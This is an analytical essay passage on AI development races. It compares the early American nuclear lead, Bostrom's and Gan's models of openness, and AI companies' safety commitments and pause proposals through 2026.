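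The United States did not pause its nuclear weapons program while it negotiated over international control of atomic energy. It tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July 1946, 17 days after presenting the Baruch Plan, and a law enacted that August stopped it from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The stockpile was only about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later, partly because many scientists had left Los Alamos for universities. It reached about 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

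In 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, the United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning. B-29s had dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but the planes sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs.

So the United States left its lead partly unused for about the first two years. The government offered to give up the lead in return for guarantees that its rival would not accept, and it did not use the time to make the technology safer on its own. An AI developer with a long lead could end up in the same position, since the extra time is most useful if the developer can get the follower to agree to something.

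### Whether openness uses up the lead

A leader can also lose its lead by sharing its work. Bostrom argues in his paper on openness that if every project can use the same algorithms, or even the same source code, projects differ mainly in computing power and data. More projects would then be close to the leader near the end of the race, and the leader might be unable to pause.

His example is a control method that takes six months to design, build and test. Nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works, because it depends on the details of the finished system. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work hands the lead to a less careful one. Some safety measures could also make an AI less effective. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a leader could use it only while it was far enough ahead to get by with a worse system. It might use that time to arrange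 an agreement that prevented anyone from ever launching the faster, unsafe version.

More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each project had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 19 percent with two projects and 65 percent with ten.

Gan's model gives the opposite result. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also raise the danger of a frontier they all shared, and each would take all of that danger into account. In the model, the labs slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

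Gan and Bostrom disagree about whether anyone can keep a last step private and whether every lab fears a catastrophe enough to stop. Gan assumes that labs publish everything immediately and that they all want to avoid the catastrophe, but concedes that real releases come late, that labs keep some research to themselves, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Bostrom worries about the one project that would go ahead anyway. His assumptions are closer to the present situation, in which the leading American companies keep their best methods secret while others publish models a few months behind them. This partial openness helps followers catch up but doesn't remove the prize for being first.

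Bostrom does not conclude that secrecy is always better. Openness makes it less likely that one small group will control the future, and reducing that risk was a stated reason for founding OpenAI. He also thinks openness about safety techniques and a project's goals is plausibly good, however one weighs the interests of present and future people.

### What AI companies have said they would do

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains one of the earliest promises about an AI race. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a competition without time for adequate precautions. It committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, it suggested, might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

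This is a promise about what OpenAI would do as a follower. Keeping it would remove the pressure on a careful leader, much as setting enmity to zero does in the 2013 model. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and the Charter does not commit it to slow down when it is ahead.

The companies' later safety policies mostly deal with rivals that are less careful. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

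Anthropic originally made a stronger promise, which did not depend on what anyone else did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put those measures in place before reaching the next level of capability.

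Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic 2026). Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. And one company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place, such as security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

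Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An appendix lists what Anthropic would do in different competitive positions.

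- If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

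"Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of progress. This threshold is close to Bostrom's crossover, so the promise to delay applies at about the stage when a month of lead could matter most.

The first commitment is almost exactly a promise to spend the lead, and it may be the most explicit one that any leading AI company has made. However, it is unlikely to apply soon. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best public model within about a week in November 2026, and neither company can see what the other has not released, so clear evidence that no competitor was close would be difficult to get. The policy also gives no number of months for "soon" or for a "significant" lead.

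Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, where the race models predict the fewest precautions. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to do so. Its argument against pausing alone is reasonable for a company with a lead of weeks, but every other company in the race can make the same argument and cite Anthropic as a competitor that will not wait.

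The companies and their staff have responded by asking for someone to slow all developers down. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 29 July more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The number later reached 1,386.

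The statement's signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that society may need the option to gain time. One of them warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

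Their request fits Gan's result that a rule for everyone achieves far more than one lab's restraint. It also addresses the problem of knowing who is ahead, because a rule for every company would need a way to check what each one was doing. The AI Futures Project has since proposed such a rule, with audited reports of how companies use their computing power and a cap on the share used for capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

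Anthropic's Dario Amodei went somewhat further in an essay on 30 November 2026. He proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and Anthropic already has a 14-day version in place, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

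In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.
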